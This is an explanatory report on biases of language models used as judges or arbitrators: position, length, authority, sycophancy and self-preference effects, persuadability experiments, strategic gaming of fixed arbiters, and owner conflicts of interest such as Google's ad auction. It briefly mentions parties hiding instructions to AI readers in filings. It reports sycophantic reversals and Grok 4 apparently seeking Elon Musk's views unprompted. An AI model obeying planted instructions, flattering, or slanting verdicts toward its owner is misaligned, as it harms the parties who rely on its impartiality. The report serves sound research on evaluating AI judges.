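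The software that extracts a verdict from a model's reply can also favour a side. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate before deciding, and their software recorded A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. If the claimant were always A, every unreadable reply would count as a win for the claimant. The researchers did not log how often this happened, so they warn that the debate itself may not explain the large changes in accuracy that followed.

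Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measure bias using pairs of answers that people have already ranked. To test for a stylistic bias, they have another model rewrite the worse answer to add an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, and rewrite the better answer to remove it. They then measure the share of the judge's correct verdicts that become wrong. Across 12 biases, this share was 35.2 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and 10.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

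These figures overstate the lean of the better judges, because some verdicts changed in the opposite direction. With Claude, 384 correct verdicts became wrong and 291 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 93 in 4,504, or about 2 per cent. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of about 22 per cent. Much of Claude's measured sensitivity was therefore instability that did not consistently favour the answer with the irrelevant feature.

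### Order of presentation

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer because of its position. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in a set of deliberately tricky pairs. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed 32.0 per cent of its verdicts. Four releases of MiniMax M2, a much stronger model, changed between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent, and the newest release changed the most.

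Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. None favoured the first answer over the second by more than 4 percentage points. But he measured this with identical answers, where a judge can declare a tie. Order may still affect the choice between different answers of similar quality.

The share of changed verdicts also does not show which position benefits. Suppose that 147 of 1,000 disputes depend on the order, and that whichever party is presented first wins 120 of them, while whichever is presented second wins the other 27. Claimants would then win 120 of these disputes if they always came first and 27 if they always came second, a difference of 93.

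Some models favour the first position. When Zhou and colleagues moved the better answer from first to second place, Qwen3-8B changed 45.8 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 7.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. This matters for arbitration because a case file normally puts the claim before the defence. The order of the questions can matter too. In Dussert's *Who judges the judges?* (2026), four small models checked chatbot replies against regulatory checklists, and reordering the questions reduced agreement with the reference answers by up to 25 percentage points.

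### Length and layout

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text that is no better than shorter text. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured an effect of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

The direction of length bias varies between models. Soumik expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without making them better, then measured how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one. The difference was +44 percentage points for Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and +40 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −4, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −12. When Soumik instead cut answers off partway through, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88 per cent of the time, so even those that rewarded padding could recognise missing content.

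Layout had a larger effect. Four of the five judges preferred text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose with the same content, by 40 to 76 points. In a small check on 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent.

These habits favour the side that can afford longer or better-presented filings. An insurer with a standard template might have an advantage over a patient who writes a short, plain letter, even if both make the same points. With a judge like Claude Sonnet 4, however, padding could hurt a party's case. A longer filing may also deserve to win because it contains more evidence, which makes bias hard to distinguish from merit. Skilled advocacy raises the same difficulty.

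### Authority, popularity and the person asking

Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite sources, whether or not the sources support them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" for the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Adding citations to the worse answer and removing them from the better one overturned 28.2 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 3.1 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Specialised training does not guarantee impartiality, since the rate was 62.5 per cent for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge.

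A judge should give weight to a relevant precedent, but a language model leans towards the side that cites authority when it gives a citation more weight than its content deserves. This would help parties with lawyers, and also parties who cite invented cases if nobody checks them.

Telling a judge model that most people prefer an answer can sway it even when an appeal to authority does not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the judge, abandoned 19.5 per cent of its correct choices when researchers told it that most people preferred the worse answer. A company that fills its file with letters from other firms in its industry could benefit from this effect.

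In tests where the question included the user's mistaken belief and the worse answer endorsed it, sycophancy led GPT-3.5-Turbo to reverse 39.7 per cent of its correct verdicts and the stronger general-purpose models to reverse 8 to 15 per cent of theirs. If an insurer's employee types that a treatment looks cosmetic and asks the model to review the claim, the model receives the insurer's opinion before the patient's file. A fixed prompt that contains neither side's view would remove the insurer's advantage.

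### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by a related model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measured it with 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before language models were widely used. The researchers removed the opening summary from each résumé and had several models write a replacement based on the rest. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the applicant's, shown in random order.

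The study measures bias as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features that might reflect real differences in quality, the larger models still scored between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 82, which means it chose its own summary about 91 per cent of the time. In a separate check with human readers, the three models tested tended to choose their own summary even when the readers thought the applicant's was better.

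The researchers also simulated hiring, with five human-written and five AI-written résumés competing for four interviews. Across the occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

Some of this may be a general preference for machine-written prose. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the preference was weaker and sometimes reversed. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points before adjustment for quality. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own work, by 12 to 15.5 points after adjustment. But when human readers' choices were used to measure quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself over a rival model. That check was small, with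 three readers for each comparison.

If disputes work the same way, the party that writes without AI help is most at risk. A tenant who writes her own statement could be at a disadvantage against a landlord whose agent drafts with any good model. The landlord might gain a little more by using the same model as the judge, which he could do deliberately if the operator publishes the model's name.

A party can also benefit without using the judge's model directly, because a judge can favour models trained on text from its own model. This bias is called *preference leakage*. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a strong bias in most of the model pairs it tested, with two exceptions. The bias was larger when the trained model was small, possibly because small models mainly learn superficial features such as format. A firm could therefore buy a drafting tool under a different brand and still get text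 that the judge favours. The firm and its opponent might both be unaware of this, because a vendor may not disclose the source of its tool's training text.

### Experiments with legal cases

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a model judge decides by the law or by how sympathetic the defendant is. They gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A senior military officer was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes. Depending on the version, he either expressed regret and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent either supported the conviction or supported reversal by requiring proof that the officer had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

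GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. It followed precedent significantly more often than chance, and the defendant's character made no significant difference, whereas the human judges showed the opposite pattern. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students in another version of the experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

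GPT-4o could not process all the documents at once, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. They acknowledge that summarising may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. When they gave newer models the full documents, sympathy affected the result in four of eight tests, though in one of those four it worked against the sympathetic defendant. Precedent usually mattered more, but sympathy evidently does affect some language models' decisions.

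The researchers also suspected that GPT-4o tended to uphold the earlier decision, because most real appeals fail and its training text would reflect that. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, it disagreed with the conviction much more often in the cases where precedent called for reversal. A tendency to uphold earlier decisions would favour whoever won the original decision, such as an insurer whose own staff had refused a claim.

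In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment first run with 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman was badly hurt in a car driven by her friend, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the result depends on which state's law applies. Wyoming courts use the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The experiment varied the court, the states and which party was more sympathetic.

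GPT-5 applied the correct law in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so in 52 per cent of their decisions. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The 200 runs covered eight versions of one dispute, so they show that GPT-5 was highly consistent on that problem but do not give its error rate for disputes in general. Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate, because South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion.

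### Whether strict rule-following is better

Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more strictly makes GPT a better judge. Legal realism, a long tradition in legal scholarship, holds that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and that doing so can prevent absurd results and maintain public confidence. Posner and Saran add that the students also followed precedent closely, yet few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

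The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because a student could be right about a precedent and still lack the other skills of a judge. The paper acknowledges that it has no objective standard for deciding whose decisions were better. For a routine claim under a clear policy, most parties would probably want the policy applied as written. But strict application preserves any advantage a company gained by writing the contract, whereas a human judge might soften a harsh clause.

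A judge can also favour one side without being swayed by sympathy. In the car accident experiment, human judges applied the damages cap in 31 per cent of decisions, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to leave an injured person without full compensation. Some of the models they tested, including GPT-4o, also avoided the cap. A test of sympathy cannot detect this lean towards injured claimants, because a judge who dislikes caps awards more to likeable and unlikeable plaintiffs alike.

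GPT-5 did not avoid the cap. But the experiment did not vary the order or length of the two sides' arguments, or whether a language model had drafted them, so GPT-5's perfect score does not show whether it has those leanings. Reading its written reasons would not settle that either. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the human judges, but none of them mentioned it. Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may likewise differ from what produced its decision, which is why some researchers look for traces of bias inside the model.

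### Randomising, retraining and recalibrating

Randomising the order takes little effort and stops either side from benefiting systematically. Claimants would win about half of the 147 order-dependent disputes in the example, whichever position the model favours, but chance would decide each of those cases.

Soumik tested a stricter method in which the model gives its verdict twice, once in each order, and a disagreement is recorded as a tie. This works well for comparing chatbots but could create a new leaning in a dispute. If the claimant has the burden of proof and the system treats a tie as a failure to meet it, the respondent wins all 147 tied cases. Sending these cases to a human would be safer, because the disagreement shows that the model is unreliable on them, not that the evidence is balanced.

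Telling judges to ignore a feature helps with some models more than others. Xu and colleagues told their judges not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. Self-preference fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3.

Zhou and colleagues went further by training the judge on examples in which the worse answer had the misleading feature and rewarding it for choosing the better one. They report that this reduced bias while largely preserving the judge's general ability. The method depends on knowing which features to include. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for unknown biases by having one model examine another's mistakes and propose explanations. They found between 14 and 48 apparent biases in each of seven models, including a preference for novel information. They counted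 any proposed bias that raised the error rate at all, so some of these may be due to chance. Still, a list of five or even twelve known leanings is unlikely to be complete.

Another approach corrects the judge's confidence afterwards, without changing the model. Suppose a judge is on average 70 per cent confident in the longer of two answers, but human reviewers prefer the longer one only 60 per cent of the time. The operator can lower the judge's confidence in such cases until it averages 60 per cent. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to make many such corrections at once, and reports less bias and better predictions on five datasets. As with training on past rulings, the corrected judge will share any leaning the reviewers have.

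### Panels of model judges

A panel of judges can outvote one member's mistake, but this helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, as language models tend to do. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues consulted the same model repeatedly and measured the correlation between its errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models.

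Under the statistical model used, a correlation of 0.7 among the three judges reduces their combined accuracy from 78.4 to 70.4 per cent, barely better than one judge alone. The observed gains were similarly small, with Qwen3-1.7B right 46.3 per cent of the time alone and 48.2 per cent as a panel of five. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have. If every member favours longer filings, a unanimous vote for the longer one adds almost no information.

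A panel can reduce one model's bias if the other members do not share it. Xu and colleagues combined each large model with two small ones that had little self-preference and took a majority vote. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 to 30 points. However, two models voting at random would have cut it to 41, because they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time, whichever summary it chose and whether or not that choice was right on the merits. An operator who adds weak models to a panel therefore needs to check how many good decisions the panel overturns along with the biased ones.

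## How the better-resourced party gains from a machine arbiter

If a model judge tends to side with the better-argued case, a party that can always afford better arguments will win more often than its cases deserve. This can happen even if the parties' names, roles and places in the file have no effect on the judge's decisions. Swapping the names would not reveal the bias, because the swap leaves the arguments unchanged.

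Part of the better-resourced party's advantage is legitimate, because courts rely on advocates to find the best legal points. But when the advantage comes from fluent writing or from knowing the arbiter's habits, the arbiter is unfairly favouring that party.

### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how much an advocate's skill affects a model judge. They used 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, which suggests that competent lawyers could reach either result. Five appeals came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

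Four language models acted as advocates. Each wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, using only the facts and the legal question. Each then wrote five more per side with the help of a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, decided the cases in 24,000 trials. In each trial, the judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

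Chance determined which advocate argued which side, so each had the better case about equally often. A judge that ignored the arguments would give each advocate about half the wins. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from an even split:

*p* = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two advocates' wins in *n* trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins.

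Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of trials. For most judges, the widest gap was between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its older GPT-4o.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest in finely balanced disputes was 73 per cent. If an insurer argued as well as the strongest advocate and its patients only as well as the weakest, the insurer would win about 730 of 1,000 such disputes, although it deserved to win about 500.

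The effect is probably smaller in routine disputes, where one answer is clearly right and a competent judge should find it whatever the parties write. But the experiment may understate the advantage of money, because all the advocates worked from the same facts, whereas a rich party can also pay for expert reports and keep better records. No one knows how human judges compare. Suttle notes in *Judge Dread?* (2026) that finding out would require experiments on the judges themselves.

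### Why zero persuadability is no ideal

The law requires decision-makers to hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless if nothing said in it could change the result, so the judge with the lowest score is not necessarily the best choice. Suttle and Lillis describe a tension between this duty and the duty to exercise independent judgment. A good judge can be moved by a good argument but doesn't always side with the most convincing advocate.

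A low score may also mean either that the judge formed its own view of the case or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these explanations. They reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. They also asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result.

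| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |

GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability in the first column, but this seems to reflect almost random choice between two persuasive sides rather than independent judgment. Reversing the order changed more than half its decisions, about as many as a coin toss would, and a single one-sided argument usually persuaded it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept to their own view when given only one side's argument, so their moderate scores are better evidence of independent judgment.

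The order of presentation changed between 11 and 58 per cent of decisions, depending on the judge. Some judges consistently favoured the first position and others the second, but many of the changes followed no consistent direction. An operator who compares judges only on persuadability could therefore buy the least stable one.

When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its earlier decision along with the opposing argument, it changed that decision in 55 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent otherwise. They attribute this to sycophancy. An arbitration service that let the losing party object to a draft decision could therefore give a large advantage to parties who know to object, unless it also heard from the winner.

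Hearing argument does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, gave GPT-5-mini 1,250 yes-or-no questions with known answers, most of them legal. In one version, copies of the model argued for each side before another copy decided. When the arguments changed the answer, the new answer was right 47 per cent of the time, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The two sides were equally skilled, so the study does not show what happens when one side argues better. But it weakens the case for accepting high persuadability in exchange for better decisions, at least on questions with definite answers.

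### Legal content and rhetorical form

Whether it is a fault for a judge to be persuadable depends partly on what persuades it. If strong advocates win by finding better legal points, then giving every advocate the points the real lawyers made should narrow the gap between strong and weak advocates. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, the gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

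In a more direct test, two copies of the same model argued against each other, and only one received the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. Only one of the eight results was individually significant, but all eight would be unlikely to favour the same side if the content of the arguments made no difference. The extra material seemed to help GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had been missing good points.

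The content of the arguments does not seem to fully explain the model judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their choices are an unreliable standard, but the model judges may be responding to something that trained readers do not value.

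A model acting as arbiter may favour an advocate for making more, or fewer, separate points. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, chose the side with more points 59 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro chose it only 43 to 45 per cent of the time. The researchers did not vary the number of points independently of their quality, so this is only a correlation. If the models do have these preferences, a party that knew which one would decide could make more points for Qwen3-8B and fewer for Gemini 3 Pro.

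### Learning what a fixed model rewards

A repeat player is well placed to discover which kinds of submission a machine arbiter favours. An insurer could use one template for its submissions in 1,000 disputes and a second in 1,000 similar ones. If it won 50 per cent with the first and 55 per cent with the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 40 such comparisons. A patient with one claim learns almost nothing about the arbiter's preferences from a single result.

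Brokerage firms already study human arbitrators to choose friendly ones, but arbitrators differ from one another and eventually retire. A fixed model has the same tendencies in every case, so a filing template that works once should keep working until the operator changes the model. A party with access to the same model could also test its drafts privately before filing. Some parties have even hidden instructions to AI readers in their documents. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation of the judge as a distinct class of security threat.

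Computer scientists study the general problem as strategic classification, the design of decision rules for people who will change their behaviour to satisfy them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The Contestant can then alter the features the rule uses, and does so if acceptance is worth the cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the Contestant's original features, so it must anticipate the alterations when choosing a rule. The paper gives efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy for some kinds of cost, but shows that for costs in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable.

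The game assumes that everyone understands the rule and responds perfectly. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out that people often learn a rule gradually, and cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. A large company can learn a legal arbiter's rule by itself, while its opponents would have to find one another first.

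### Who pays when the arbiter resists gaming

If some claimants inflate weak claims, an arbiter can raise its standard until inflating them is no longer worthwhile. But people with valid claims must then meet the higher standard too. Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* as the average amount that deserving applicants would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in accuracy over a rule that ignores gaming increases this burden.

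The increase is also unequal. If the same improvement costs one group κ times as much as another, and the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their burdens is

(κ − 1) × the burden on the group with lower costs.

Raising the standard widens the gap between what the two parties must spend to win. Suppose a program scores claims over rental deposits and accepts those that reach 50. A letting agency with a standard template can raise a claim's score for $2 a point, while a tenant filing for the first time needs $10 worth of time and advice for each point. Each has a valid claim that would score 45 if written plainly, so the agency spends $10 to reach 50 and the tenant spends $50. If the operator raises the standard to 60 to deter padding, the agency spends $30 and the tenant $150. A tenant whose valid claim is worth $100 will now give up.

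These results are mathematical, and even the researchers' illustration with US credit scores relies on assumed costs. They still show that making a rule harder to game can help the arbiter while hurting the people who find it hardest to comply. Milli and colleagues recommend a standard somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that best resists it. They also suggest dropping requirements that are expensive to meet and add little accuracy, as some universities have done with standardised admissions tests. An arbiter might do the same by using a short standard form.

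### Whether cheap AI advocates close the gap

AI may also reduce the better-resourced party's advantage by making good advocacy cheap. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to draft her claim. If both parties argue equally well, a judge that is easily persuaded won't favour either of them for that reason. Suttle and Lillis's results offer some support for this, because most judges showed the least preference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two advocates of similar strength.

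The weakest advocate in the experiment was a widely available AI model, and with some judges it lost to a newer model about nine times in ten. Having a chatbot is therefore not enough if the other side has a much better one. An arbitration service could reduce the difference by offering both parties the same drafting tool.

The best evidence from real disputes concerns people who represent themselves in US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that their share of civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from a long-term average of about 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, whose cases roughly doubled to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. In a sample of complaints, the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from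 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's paper cannot prove AI is driving the increase. They do not claim to have shown causation, but they think the pattern is hard to explain without AI. The increase was concentrated in simpler types of case, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and largely absent from patent and securities litigation.

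More people without lawyers are reaching court, but little evidence suggests that they are winning more often. They lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints that people had written without lawyers or court forms, and compared those whose style suggested AI drafting with the rest. The AI-style complaints contained 37 per cent more legal citations per thousand words, yet courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the others. The AI-style complaints won 6.4 per cent of the time and the others 8.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

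This does not show that AI drafting harms a case, because people with weaker claims may be more likely to use it, the style measure will misclassify some complaints, and many recent cases are still open. The data also give little reason to think the poorest litigants have gained most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after chatbots became widely available.

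AI could help claimants get larger settlements, a benefit that court records could miss. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes AI-assisted plaintiffs as a costly new opponent for large law firms. In Priest and Klein's model of settlement, if a claimant's AI-drafted filings raise the respondent's legal costs by $10,000, the respondent should be willing to pay $10,000 more to settle, even if the claimant's chance of winning has not changed. This extra leverage would be just as useful to someone with a bad claim. Cohen-Sasson's dismissal figures exclude settlements, so they would not capture this effect.

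Human judges decided all these cases, and the extra citations evidently did not persuade them. Some model judges give citations too much weight, and many prefer machine-written prose, so the same complaints might do better before a model judge. That could narrow the gap between rich and poor claimants, but partly by letting unfounded claims succeed.

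## Arbiters whose owner has a stake in the result

A well-resourced party may have to study an arbiter for years to learn what it rewards, but the owner can change the arbiter itself. The conflict of interest is easiest to see when a company runs a market and also competes in it. It is harder to see when a language model follows its owner's opinions without any published instruction to do so, and hardest when somebody has secretly trained a model to serve them.

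### Google's advertising auction

When someone opens a web page, its owner, the publisher, can auction the advertising space before the page finishes loading. A program called a publisher ad server runs the sale for the publisher. It takes offers from several exchanges, and each exchange collects bids from buying tools that act for advertisers. Google has major products at all three levels: the ad server DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the exchange AdX, and the buying tools Google Ads and DV360. AdX keeps about a fifth of each sale, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, so Google earns more when AdX wins.

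DFP is therefore an arbiter between exchanges, one of which belongs to its owner. A US court and the European Commission both found that Google used this position to favour AdX. A court brief by the US Department of Justice sets out how the methods changed. At first, a feature called First Look let AdX buy space before other exchanges could compete for it. Publishers got round this with header bidding, which *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes as code in the header of a web page that offers the space to several exchanges before passing it to Google. Google then turned First Look into Last Look, which showed AdX the best rival bid before AdX made its own, so that AdX could win by bidding a penny more.

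A simplified auction shows how much that information can be worth. Two exchanges have one buyer each, and each buyer values a thousand views at some amount between $0 and $6, with every amount equally likely. If neither sees the other's bid and the winner pays what it bid, each does best to bid half its value. Each wins half the auctions, and the publisher earns $2 on average. If AdX can see the rival's bid, it can beat that bid by a penny whenever its own buyer values the space at more than that price. The rival still does best to bid half its value, but it wins only a quarter of the auctions, and the publisher's average revenue falls to $1.50. In another quarter, AdX wins although the rival's buyer valued the space more.

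The higher bid wins each of these auctions, so an auditor who checked only that would find nothing wrong. The advantage comes from bidding last. If the two exchanges bid in the opposite order, the rival would win three quarters of the auctions.

Google later began to vary AdX's share of the revenue between auctions, which the court found had compounded the harm. It then introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals, one way they had offset AdX's advantages. According to Kirkwood, the Justice Department discovered that the rules were explicitly meant to undermine header bidding.

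Google also favoured AdX on the buying side. According to the European Commission's announcement, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and placed its bids mainly on AdX. Witnesses at the US trial said that publishers had to use DFP because nothing else gave them full access to those advertisers, so a publisher who thought DFP unfair could not easily leave.

Google can't defend DFP as merely applying somebody else's rules, because it wrote those rules and owned the exchange they favoured.

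Google denies that its customers are trapped. Its *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology* argues that publishers and advertisers regularly combine its tools with competitors' and choose Google because its products work well. It cites industry studies in which the average large publisher uses six platforms to sell advertising, and describes Google's fees as transparent and in line with the industry's. AdExchanger's *Google won't have to break up its ad tech business* reports that Google also says it stopped using First Look and Last Look years ago. The American court accepted part of Google's case, rejecting the claim that it had monopolised a separate market for advertisers' networks. But publishers' use of several platforms doesn't answer the complaint about the auction, since Last Look is only useful when there are rival bids to beat.

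### Whether conduct rules are enough

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together. The Justice Department and 17 states then asked her to make Google sell AdX, make DFP's final auction logic public and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP. She refused on 2 September 2026, and in an opinion released two weeks later she called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed".

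Instead, she ordered Google to change how it treats its rivals. Google may not bring back First Look or Last Look, and it must drop Unified Pricing Rules for all indirect sales. AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, the main provider of header bidding. Google Ads may not favour Google's own tools when it bids for this space. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google also agreed during the remedies proceedings to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work, which should make them easier for outsiders to check.

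Google had argued that rules of this kind would be enough. In its post-trial brief, it pointed out that the government's lead economist had agreed, when the judge asked, that a sale would be unnecessary if the rules were well designed and enforced. According to PYMNTS, Google's lawyer Karen Dunn told the court that a break-up would be technically difficult and that the chaotic transition would hurt customers.

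*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) criticises the ruling for giving too little weight to Google's record. The plaintiffs had shown that Google tended to replace one unfair policy with another, and that it had violated remedies ordered in other countries. The judge replied that break-ups are not meant to guarantee that a monopolist will have no incentive to offend again. She was also troubled that the plaintiffs had no committed buyer for AdX, and thought that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising.

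A sale would remove Google's motive to favour AdX. Conduct rules leave that motive in place and depend on someone noticing each new way Google favours AdX. Google's move from First Look to Last Look suggests that banning a named practice is not enough. The order prohibits discriminatory bidding in general, but Google and the Justice Department still had to work out what that means in detail. A monitor and a technical committee will watch for violations for six years, though the plaintiffs wanted fifteen. DV360, which large advertisers use, is exempt from the data-sharing and interoperability requirements.

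The American case may continue. The judge gave the two sides 30 days to propose a final judgment, according to Digiday. Google said before the ruling that it would appeal, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department has not ruled out challenging the judge's refusal to order a break-up.

The European Commission has taken a harder line on a sale but has not ordered one. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for conduct going back to at least 2014, told it to stop favouring AdX, and gave it 60 days to propose a way to end the conflict of interest. The Commission had already signalled that only a sale of some services would do so, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU fines Google €2.95 billion for ad breaches*. That November, Google offered to change its conduct instead. Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à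 nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026) reports that a year after the fine the Commission was still considering what to do, and that the American ruling had put a new obstacle in its way. A forced sale would be unusual, since the Commission has imposed structural remedies in only two earlier antitrust cases, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff points out.

Google's search engine also ranks its owner's services alongside those of other companies. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in these rankings (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists comparison shopping, flights, trains and lodging among the services that Google ranked too favourably.

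### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In the advertising cases, investigators could find out how the auction worked and get evidence of why Google had designed it that way. The cause of a language model's behaviour can be much harder to establish.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a language model billed as "truth-seeking". Users soon noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested political questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch then reproduced the behaviour on several other controversial topics. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from the reasoning Grok showed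 a user: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." Users said this happened unprompted in new conversations.

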